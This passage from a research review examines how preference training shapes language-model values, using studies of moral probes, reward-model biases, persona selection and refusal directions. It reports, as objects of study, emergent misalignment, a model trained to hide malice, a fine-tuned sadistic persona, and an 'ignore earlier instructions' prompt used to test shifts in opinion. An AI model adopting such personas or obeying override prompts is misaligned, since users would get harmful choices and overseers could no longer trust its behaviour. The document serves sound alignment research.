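| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
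| Toxic responses | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Correct answers to arithmetic problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Solved coding problems | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

The tuned model's manner of responding carried over almost completely. On the first four tests and a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the combination closed 88% of the gap between the base and tuned 70B models on average. The tokens that gained most on the truthfulness test belonged to phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic, the change affected the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the reasoning, more than twice as much as the right-hand side, where it fills in the result. These results fit the idea that tuning mostly affects style and reasoning while facts come from pretraining.

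Skills carried over less well. The combination remained about 20 points behind the tuned 70B model in arithmetic and 18 points behind in coding, where the larger base model added little to what the small coding model could do alone. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on recent news articles and applied the change to GPT-3.5, which raised its accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%. This result is harder to reconcile with calling the ratio a preference, because the ratio, supposedly a reward, carried world knowledge.

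Later work has extended the method. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5B reasoning model improved a 32B model's results on mathematics, science and coding by a relative 21.5%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) transferred post-training between models with different tokenizers. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimated the change that training would make, without training even a small model. All of these methods change a model's output probabilities but not its weights.

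### What the formula leaves out

Their success is evidence that much of what tuning adds doesn't depend on how much the model knows, but not that a tuned network stores the addition separately. The formula isn't evidence of separate storage either, because log π equals log π_ref plus the difference between the two for any two models that share a vocabulary and give every answer a nonzero probability.

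Two tiny networks could both give three answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. One stores the reference probabilities and the rewards separately and combines them when it runs. Setting its rewards to zero recovers the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The other stores only the final probabilities, so it has no rewards to set to zero. The training objective scores both networks equally because it depends only on their outputs.

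Proxy tuning resembles the first network because it runs three models side by side. Liu and colleagues could scale the added change with a single number. As they increased it, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 of the normal strength. An ordinary assistant has only one set of weights, and knowing that its outputs factor in this way doesn't give an engineer a similar number to adjust.

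## Are human values already represented before any preference training?

The log-ratio between an assistant and its base model leaves out any values that the base model already had. Researchers have probed base models for these values and found that the models learn a good deal about human morality from text alone. How good the results look depends on the probe's task, because separating moral text from other text is easier than separating right from wrong.

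### Early searches for a moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for morality in BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and used BERT to convert each question into a vector. They found the first principal component, the line along which these vectors varied most, and scored new phrases by their position on it.

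On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1 and "killing time" scored 0.4. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. Given two similar statements, one acceptable and one not, the method picked the acceptable one 84% of the time. It also made mistakes, such as scoring "eating meat" at −0.6, close to "eating humans" at −0.7, though the online participants rated eating meat at 0.8.

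The researchers had chosen verbs that earlier work had marked as clearly good, bad or neutral. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best, so some of the moral content came from the choice of verbs. They also used a version of BERT that had been further trained to compare sentences, so the result isn't evidence about pretraining alone.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors. The test used pairs of scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating an apple that turned out to be sour and eating a capsule of laundry detergent. The first principal component alone ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly. A version of BERT trained on the whole set of labelled examples scored 74.6%.

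Freire and colleagues used labels only at the last step, to learn which end of the line was pleasant and where to draw the boundary. But they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios also helped. If people write thousands of scenarios to differ in pleasantness, pleasantness is likely to be one of the main ways the vectors differ. The labels recorded only how pleasant a typical American would find each scenario, which is a small part of wellbeing.

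### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven base models and the post-trained (instruction-tuned) version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion weights. The study used Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which divides moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity.

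The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand a published set of short scenarios to about 200 per foundation, which human experts then checked. Another set described people breaking social conventions without doing anything immoral. The researchers computed a direction for Care at a given layer by averaging the activations at the last token of the Care scenarios and subtracting the same average for the convention scenarios. The sets were similar in length, and the moral scenarios weren't consistently more negative in tone, so neither length nor tone is likely to explain the results.

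The directions were tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. If the Care direction works, posts about Care should score higher along it than non-moral posts. This held for all five foundations in all seven base models. The gap between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 within-set standard deviations.

A distance of 0.16 is very small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, the curves would overlap by about 94%, and even at 0.71 they would overlap by about 72%. In random pairs of one moral and one non-moral post, the moral post scored higher just over 55% of the time in the weakest cases, compared with 50% by chance. In the median base model, it scored higher 56% of the time for Loyalty and 61% for Authority.

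Those figures also come from the best layer for each model and foundation, chosen from the layers where the moral posts scored higher. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower in an average of 33% of layers. The base models seem to encode something about each foundation, but along these directions the difference is only a slight tendency across many posts and would be of little use for classifying a single post.

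Some foundations were also more distinct than others. Loyalty and Authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27, while Sanctity was separate from the others in 12 of them.

### What post-training changed

The effects of post-training varied. At the layer where the base model had scored highest, the distance for Care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the distance for Sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five distances fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Some decline is expected because other models will often score lower at a layer chosen for the base model's highest score. The increases are therefore stronger evidence of a real change than the falls. Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models, cutting the share of reversed layers from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

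Yu and colleagues then steered the models along these directions while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the steering strength, so the directions do affect what a model writes.

The shifts were often small, however. The strongest push in the main experiment was 20% of the typical length of an activation. Going by the reported slopes, it moved the answers of the base Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and those of the instruction-tuned version by about 0.28. For Mistral-7B, the shifts were about 0.03 in the base version and 0.52 in the instruction-tuned one. In the Qwen models, though, the base versions responded two to four times as strongly as the instruction-tuned ones.

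Pushes of this size had little effect on the models' general knowledge. Across the 11 models tested, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Doubling the push lowered the base Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.2 points.

### Moral sentences and their neutral twins

Probes give much stronger results on cleaner text than on messy Reddit posts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed three OLMo base models and added liberty as a sixth moral foundation. Each moral sentence was paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Probes trained on 32 pairs per foundation distinguished moral from neutral sentences with close to 100% accuracy, even in the earliest layers. Each test had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

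The directions for the six foundations overlapped by 0.26 on average, or about 75 degrees apart. The model therefore has more than one detector for moral content, but the directions share something. To test whether any six probes would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built six more the same way for non-moral properties, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality. These overlapped by only 0.013.

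When the non-moral probes shared one pool of neutral sentences instead of using neutral twins, their overlap rose to 0.53, because every probe had partly learned to detect the same neutral text.

The saved copies of the smallest model show when this structure appeared.

| Training step | Average overlap between foundations | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
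| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The model learned the distinction early in training, from predicting text. Before training, the probes did no better than chance, so they weren't finding patterns that any large network would contain.

The part that the six directions share may still not be morality. Sentences about betrayal or cruelty are also emotionally charged, so the shared part could be a response to emotional charge in general. Reblitz-Richardson used sentiment as one of the controls, but did not build the set of emotional, non-moral probes, with their own neutral twins, needed to rule this out.

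The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. A second set of directions, built from published scenarios, overlapped with the first by only 0.07 to 0.21 for the same foundation. The second set was bound to be noisy because it used only five scenarios per foundation, but the low overlap is still a reason not to treat any one vector as the model's single direction for Care.

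### Telling right from wrong

A probe can detect that a sentence is about harm without capturing any judgement that harm is bad. Yu and colleagues derived their directions by comparing moral scenarios with breaches of convention, so the directions may track a scenario's topic more than whether anyone did wrong. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, features close to the Care direction responded to text about early childhood and safety policy.

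In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 open models represent moral opposites, such as care and harm, as opposites. They took the clearest cases of each from a set of actions that crowdworkers had judged. For each model, they averaged the activations for care and for harm separately, then subtracted the average over all actions from each. The two resulting vectors should point in opposite directions if a model treats care and harm as opposites, but in 18 of the 23 models they pointed in broadly similar directions. The vectors for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model.

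The models also captured differences of degree only weakly. People consider killing a clearer case of harm than a slap, so a model that organised harm the same way would place killing closer to the average for harm. Across all models and categories, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. The best linear probe explained only 26% of the variation in the ratings. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model gave similar results.

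Noise explains some of this, since each judgment came from a single crowdworker. Care and harm also share a subject. A hug and a slap are both things one person does to another's body, so a model could represent them similarly and still encode which one is kind.

Another approach is to have a base model label moral cases itself, without any human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) does this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. The algorithm randomly labels a few statements true or false, then proposes new labels and changes to old ones. It scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from all the others, and penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" true. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally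 one that doesn't, to avoid settling too early on a poor set of labels.

The resulting labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time in all four base models on a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. On commonsense morality questions from the ETHICS benchmark, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral-7B. Both models reached only 60% when choosing the more pleasant of two scenarios. ETHICS had been public for years when developers trained these models, so some of its answers may have been in the pretraining text.

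When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the questions directly, the base models did worse than their chat versions. Base models evidently contain more information about moral judgments than their direct answers show, so an auditor who relied on those answers could conclude that post-training taught a model things it had already learned.

A third test asked whether various groups have particular human rights. The method made errors in 4.1% of cases, compared with 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models answering directly. Some of these errors may not be moral failings, because a model that rejects the claim that refugees have the right to move freely within a country could be describing how states treat refugees. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have".

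### Knowledge that serves any character

These studies support the first step of Wentworth's argument, that a good predictor of human text will have learned what people value. His second step, that models store this knowledge in a simple form, has more mixed support. Simple directions pick out moral subject matter in carefully matched sentences but recover finer judgments poorly. The model can still produce many of those judgments when its labels must be consistent with each other.

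Knowledge of values is therefore part of world knowledge, and pretraining doesn't produce a value-free model. To get a model that knows all the facts but doesn't understand values, developers would have to remove most of what people write about each other from its training data.

This evidence doesn't show what the model itself prefers. The probes read a model's activations as it processed sentences someone else had written, and the labels recorded crowdworkers' judgments of those sentences. As in the miser example, a base model can use what it has learned about care to write uncaring characters.

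Steering also doesn't settle whether a base model has preferences of its own. When the model fills in a moral questionnaire, it is continuing a document that many different people could have filled in. Pushing along the Sanctity direction may change which respondent it imitates, or how that respondent answers, without changing any preferences of the model's own. To find such preferences, researchers need something that both predicts and changes the model's choices, as Gilg and colleagues' probe did for an assistant choosing between tasks.

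## Does preference training give a model new values or select among those learned from text?

A base model can write as a kind character or a cruel one. Preference training might give the assistant values that none of the base model's characters had, or it might only make one of those characters the default. If it mostly selects among existing characters, the result should depend on what the base model learned from text, and two different base models should keep some of their differences after identical preference training.

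### The same comparisons, different reward models

Reward models allow a direct test because developers make them by further training an existing language model on raters' comparisons. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open-weight reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

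They then compared the rankings of 263 words that psychologists use to study two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 prompts that asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed across 27 prompts that asked for something bad, so the models were not just scoring certain words highly whatever the prompt.

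The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and was one of emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Results for moral foundations were less clear. The Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing, which looks more like a tendency to use those words than a value.

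To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons or more substantially weakened the difference, but did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which favours communion even more strongly than Gemma. Two reward models trained by others still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write and may have preserved its bias too.

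The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before and after post-training, so it began in pretraining. But when a base model gives "freedom" a high probability, it is predicting what people write. That prediction becomes a preference only when developers build a reward model from the base model and train an assistant to score well on it. The reward models therefore judged answers partly by what they had learned about people's values in pretraining, although no rater had asked for this.

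### Where an assistant's opinions come from

Assistants can pick up values before preference training begins, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when they learn to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout post-training and asked them 550 questions on contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

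Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an early ChatGPT model, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38 in a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15. Developers use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration, but among the training answers relevant to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

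Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the usual preference data then change these values very little, because the winning and losing answers differ mainly in style. That conclusion is too strong for some of their results. On climate change, preference training raised the supportive share by 0.20 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both shifts are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

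The researchers also wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances to test preference training with a clear signal. DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards one it rarely took. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction unless the researchers loosened the penalty for drifting from the saved copy. In the formula for the ideal result, rewarding a stance multiplies its existing odds, which suggests why the starting point matters so much. With β = 1, giving one stance a reward of 1 and all others 0 raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 5% to only about 13%.

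### Opinions that go beyond the training questions

If training selects among characters, teaching a model some of a group's opinions should also change its answers to questions it hasn't seen. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, comparing groups by party, education and religion. For each comparison, they built eleven training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

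They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B in five ways: with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards.

The agreement score is the number of answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. Amplification is this score minus the first group's share of the training answers. Suppose the first group is Democrats and 70% of the training answers are Democratic. If the model then gives 90 Democratic answers and 10 Republican ones, its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

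On reworded versions of training questions, all five methods amplified the imbalance of opinions in the data. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities, so it did not come only from counting each model's top choice. Having the model reason before answering kept its opinions closer to the balance in the data. The training method affected amplification more than the base model or demographic group did. SFT alone and the sequences ending in DPO amplified most, while SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified least.

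Answers also moved towards the more common group on questions that training had not covered, but the shift was smaller and levelled off once that group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. One would expect this if the model had already learned which opinions tend to go together, so that training on a few Democratic answers made it more likely to give others. But survey questions often resemble one another, so some of the shift may reflect similar wording or subject matter.

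The earliest training also had effects that might not show in a model's later answers. Liu and colleagues tried to make models trained in two stages switch to the other party's answers. In one test, they told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give those answers. In another, they scaled back the final stage's weight changes.

| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after final stage | Answers switched by instruction | Answers switched by scaling back weights |
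|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 7% |
| Republican | Neutral | 7% | 1% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% |

The last figure is partly expected, since scaling back the final stage moves the weights towards those of the earlier, Republican-leaning model. The first two rows are more surprising. Both kinds of model gave balanced answers, so an auditor who looked only at those answers would have missed that the models that had started out Republican were far harder to move by instruction.

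How easily a leaning could be removed also depended on the training method. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed it whatever the starting point. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong leaning, and training paths with GRPO never restored balance from some starting points. This is probably because GRPO learns only from answers the model still produces. If every sample gives the Republican answer, there is no Democratic answer to reward. In that respect, GRPO selects among the model's existing answers, whereas SFT can supply an answer the model would never have given.

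These experiments give mixed evidence on separability. Changing the mix of opinions had no systematic effect on measured knowledge, as scored by eight general benchmarks. But the opinions also affected answers to questions that didn't ask for opinions. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering mathematics, commonsense and exam subjects, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the original models' leanings in every combination tested, although the data contained no explicit opinion questions.

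### Measuring preferences by choice

Answers to a survey may not match what an assistant chooses to do, which is why Gilg and colleagues worked from choices between tasks. Their pool of 6,000 tasks included coding, fiction, mathematics and harmful requests. The score they gave each task is a utility from a Thurstone model, a standard way of analysing pairwise comparisons. It assumes that a task's appeal varies around a fixed average, the utility μ, and that the chooser takes whichever task appeals more at that moment:

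P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here σ is how much a task's appeal varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If both tasks have σ = 1, the one with utility 1 higher is chosen about 76% of the time. Only differences between utilities matter, so the utilities have no natural zero, like the rewards that DPO recovers.

The probe predicts these utilities from activations at the end of the user's message. Its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.83 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 for Qwen-3.5-122B on topics left out of the probe's training. But a probe might do this just by recognising what a request is about. For example, if an assistant avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects harm could predict many of its choices.

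As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into a vector but makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on either assistant, especially on new topics. Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe came to score harmful tasks above benign ones. On the same conversations, the encoder's probe still scored harmful tasks 1.01 below benign ones, compared with 3.23 below under the default assistant.

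The encoder is an imperfect control because its scores reversed in another test, when an instruction to lie raised its scores for false statements above those for true ones. Gemma's own reversal on harmful tasks was clear only at the end of the assistant's answer. At the end of the user's message, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

Gilg and colleagues got clearer evidence by changing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. In one example, the character finds TED talks on AI either fascinating or painfully dull. They measured how far this change moved the probe's score for each of 50 tasks. The score for the task matching the interest moved most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The probe was therefore picking up what the character liked, not only what the task was about.

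Steering along the probe's direction gave almost complete control over Gemma's choices, while steering along a random direction of the same size had no effect. But removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, and removing random directions changed more of them. The model can evidently choose by other means when this direction is missing. Gilg and colleagues also found directions perpendicular to the probe's that predicted choices well on familiar topics, though not on new ones.

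### One direction for several characters

The same direction carried over to other characters. In addition to the default assistant, Gilg and colleagues used prompts to give Gemma six personas: an evil character, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, it should have predicted another persona's choices no better than the assistant's own utilities did.

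A probe trained on the assistant's activations predicted the utilities of all six personas better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities, but 0.24 with the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations. Probes trained on each of the other personas also beat the same kind of baseline on every persona they weren't trained on. The prediction for the evil persona is still weak, and each probe remained biased towards the persona it was trained on. The personas seem to share only part of a system for representing preferences.

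Steering along the assistant's direction moved the six personas' chances of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose a benign task, so it wasn't just making the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended answers, the same steering made the evil persona more evil, while the default assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to encode what is good by the current character's standards rather than a fixed list of good things.

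This supports selection because a model that can reuse one evaluative direction for many characters doesn't need a new one for the assistant. But all the models in the study had already been post-trained, so post-training, rather than pretraining, could have created the shared direction and made it available to every character.

The results on Qwen also call for caution. At the layer Gilg and colleagues judged most promising, the probe scored 0.946 at predicting Qwen's utilities, higher than Gemma's probe. But steering Qwen along the probe's direction changed its chance of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't increase the effect. The test covered only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts and may respond less to this kind of steering.

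The other failure bears more directly on whether training creates something new. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it sadistic, which put the character in its weights and not only in a prompt. The trained model picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Each probe predicted its own character's utilities well, scoring 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the assistant's, so almost nothing transferred. Scores on a general knowledge exam and a mathematics test stayed within about one point of the original model's.

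Training thus changed the model's preferences greatly while leaving its measured knowledge almost intact. The model also appears to represent the new preferences partly differently. That difference may be due to Qwen's size or design, because a probe transferred between characters trained into the weights of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe predicted the utilities of a character trained to hide malice at 0.25, even though that character's utilities correlated with the ordinary assistant's at −0.14.

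### The case for selecting a persona

The persona selection model is a more general account of how training changes an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. If an assistant inserts security flaws into code without being asked, a malicious character explains this better than an honest one. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code also leads a model to express wishes to harm people. It would also explain why this broader change does not occur when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, since writing the same code on request is weak evidence about the writer's character.

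Evidence from inside models also suggests that preference training selects among values learned from text. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of GPT-4o, which found that a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Dictionaries of features learned from base models usually work well on their post-trained versions too.

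Emotions may be part of the same shared material. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, the study found these directions by comparing average activations across stories generated for different emotions, and the directions affected what the model wrote. A model could reuse directions found through fictional characters to portray an assistant. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a post-trained model, so we can't conclude from this finding alone that the directions came from pretraining.

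Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may lead researchers to overestimate how much post-training reuses features learned from human text. Those features may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, and researchers tend to report what they can interpret. Under the theory, post-training also *refines* the assistant, so it could produce traits that no character in the text had.

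### Preferences that base models lack

The clearest sign that preference training adds something new comes from a coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message promising a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to work out how to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before giving the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and both assignments of heads and tails, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

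Claude was completing the user's text, and the assistant does not control how a coin lands, so a preference that applied only to the assistant's own lines should not have affected the result. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a similar effect in several families of open-weight models. The preference for harmless tasks was small or close to zero in base models, appeared during post-training and grew with model size. Training on a narrow set of examples could shift the preference on the user's turn even when those examples contained no user turns. Nguyen concludes that post-training also changes how the model represents the user.

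Neither result rules out selection. When a base model reads about a coin toss, no particular character's wishes should affect the outcome, so it should predict 50% even if it can represent many characters' preferences. After post-training, the model may treat the whole conversation as a story about the assistant, and authors sometimes arrange events to suit their characters. A fairer comparison would use a base model prompted to portray a helpful assistant. If its predictions for the user's turn then showed the same preference, post-training would have made an existing pattern the default.

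Base models seem to lack a stable set of preferences. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred models' values from quick decisions in everyday dilemmas, then from the order in which they presented arguments in longer answers. The two sets of inferred values were very weakly correlated in base models, and post-training improved the match modestly. The weak correlation is consistent with a base model switching between characters, although base models are also worse at following an instruction to put their most important arguments first.

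The finished assistant also differs from a typical person drawn from the training text. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest national population than any two national populations were from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, but comparing models with people can't by itself show which training stage is responsible. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) provides better evidence because it compares base models with their own post-trained versions. Post-training made models less like people in every model family tested, and the effect was larger in newer models.

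Selection could account for some of this distance, because the text models learn from includes fictional characters, such as tireless, polite machines, that resemble few survey respondents. But the loss of human-likeness was largest in reasoning and in tests of how people process language. Selecting different values is a poor explanation for those losses, so post-training evidently changes more than which character the model adopts.

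The evidence suggests that text supplies most of the material for an assistant's values, while post-training makes some of it stable and extends its influence to cases where a base model shows no preference. How much more post-training adds may depend on its scale. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve difficult chess puzzles during later training. They expect larger post-training runs to leave more room for goals that belong to no persona, although they had not found that their theory had become less accurate after post-training expanded in 2025.

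## Where in the network does preference training make its changes?

If preference training mostly selects among characters that a base model can already produce, it may not need to change much of the network. The changes might also be confined to one part of it, away from the weights that store facts, which would make values separable from knowledge by location. Researchers have looked for such a part by comparing the activations and weights of models before and after post-training. By several measures the changes are small, but nobody has found a part of the network that holds only values.

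### Facts stay where they were

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's assistant version and with a version that other developers had trained only to imitate example answers. They first mapped where each model holds facts, using pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They used activation patching, which meant copying one activation at a time, for every token and layer, from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one. If the model then leans towards calling the false statement true, that activation carries information about the fact.

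In every model, the activations that mattered were at the city, country and last tokens. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's map correlated with each post-trained model's map at about 0.98 or above. Results for the Mistral-7B family were similar, except on one set where a model called most of the false statements true whatever the researchers did.

The correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set values in the weaker half of the scale to zero, so some of the agreement is on which activations don't matter. Single points still differed by as much as half the scale. The maps are also only indirect evidence about the weights that store a fact, because they show where the fact makes a difference while the model runs.

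The researchers then copied activations between models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore left the old way of representing facts usable and added new ways that the base model can't use, even though the facts stayed in the same places.

### Truth and refusal

Du and colleagues also looked for a truth direction in each model by subtracting its average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in similar directions. A probe built from the base model's activations worked about as well on the assistant as one built from the assistant's own, with accuracy between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher on six sets of statements. The base model's direction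 also steered the assistant's true-or-false answers about as well as the assistant's own direction did.

Refusal gave a different result. The researchers found each model's refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models. They then added each direction to activations for harmless requests to test whether it made a model refuse them.

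| Direction added | Imitation-only model refuses | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| The model's own | 100% | 100% |
| The base model's | 85% | 8% |

A low cosine similarity doesn't mean that a direction has no effect, since the base model's direction worked quite well in the imitation-only model. The gap between 85% and 8% can't be confidently attributed to preference training, because the two post-trained models also come from different developers and were trained on different data.

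Post-training changed the refusal direction but not the truth direction, which is consistent with it altering values and leaving knowledge alone. However, the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal" direction may mostly mark dangerous subject matter that the model recognises but usually doesn't refuse. Refusal is also a narrow behaviour, which a model could learn without valuing anyone's safety.

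### The case for a single layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues that the effects of preference training are concentrated in the middle of the network. The experiment used the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and 80 pairs of responses that people had compared. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated a margin:

margin = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

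He replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the assistant's and recalculated the margin. Patching the middle layers raised it most, while patching early or late layers had little effect. He then used a regression that discards weak predictors to predict the gain from how far each layer's activations had moved, and it kept only layer 8. Patching just the four largest components of the assistant's activations at layer 9 raised the margin by 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete activations.

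This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so a larger shift at that layer went with a smaller gain, which is odd if the layer is the source of the preferred behaviour. Chaudhury also gives two figures for the share of variation in the activations that the four components account for, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table. If the table is right, patching four components is nearly the same as patching everything, and the low-rank result shows very little.

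The activation at layer 8 includes whatever the earlier layers have written to the shared stream, so patching it also brings along their changes. The experiment could therefore show a peak at layer 8 even if training had altered every earlier layer and left layer 8 alone. Chaudhury also acknowledges that the results come from a single pair of models and may not hold for others.

### Toxic vectors that DPO left in place

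In an older study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced a preference to individual weights. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model even in 2024, write less toxic text. Part of each layer in such a model is a set of units that each compare the incoming activation with a stored pattern. The closer the match, the more a unit adds of a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely.

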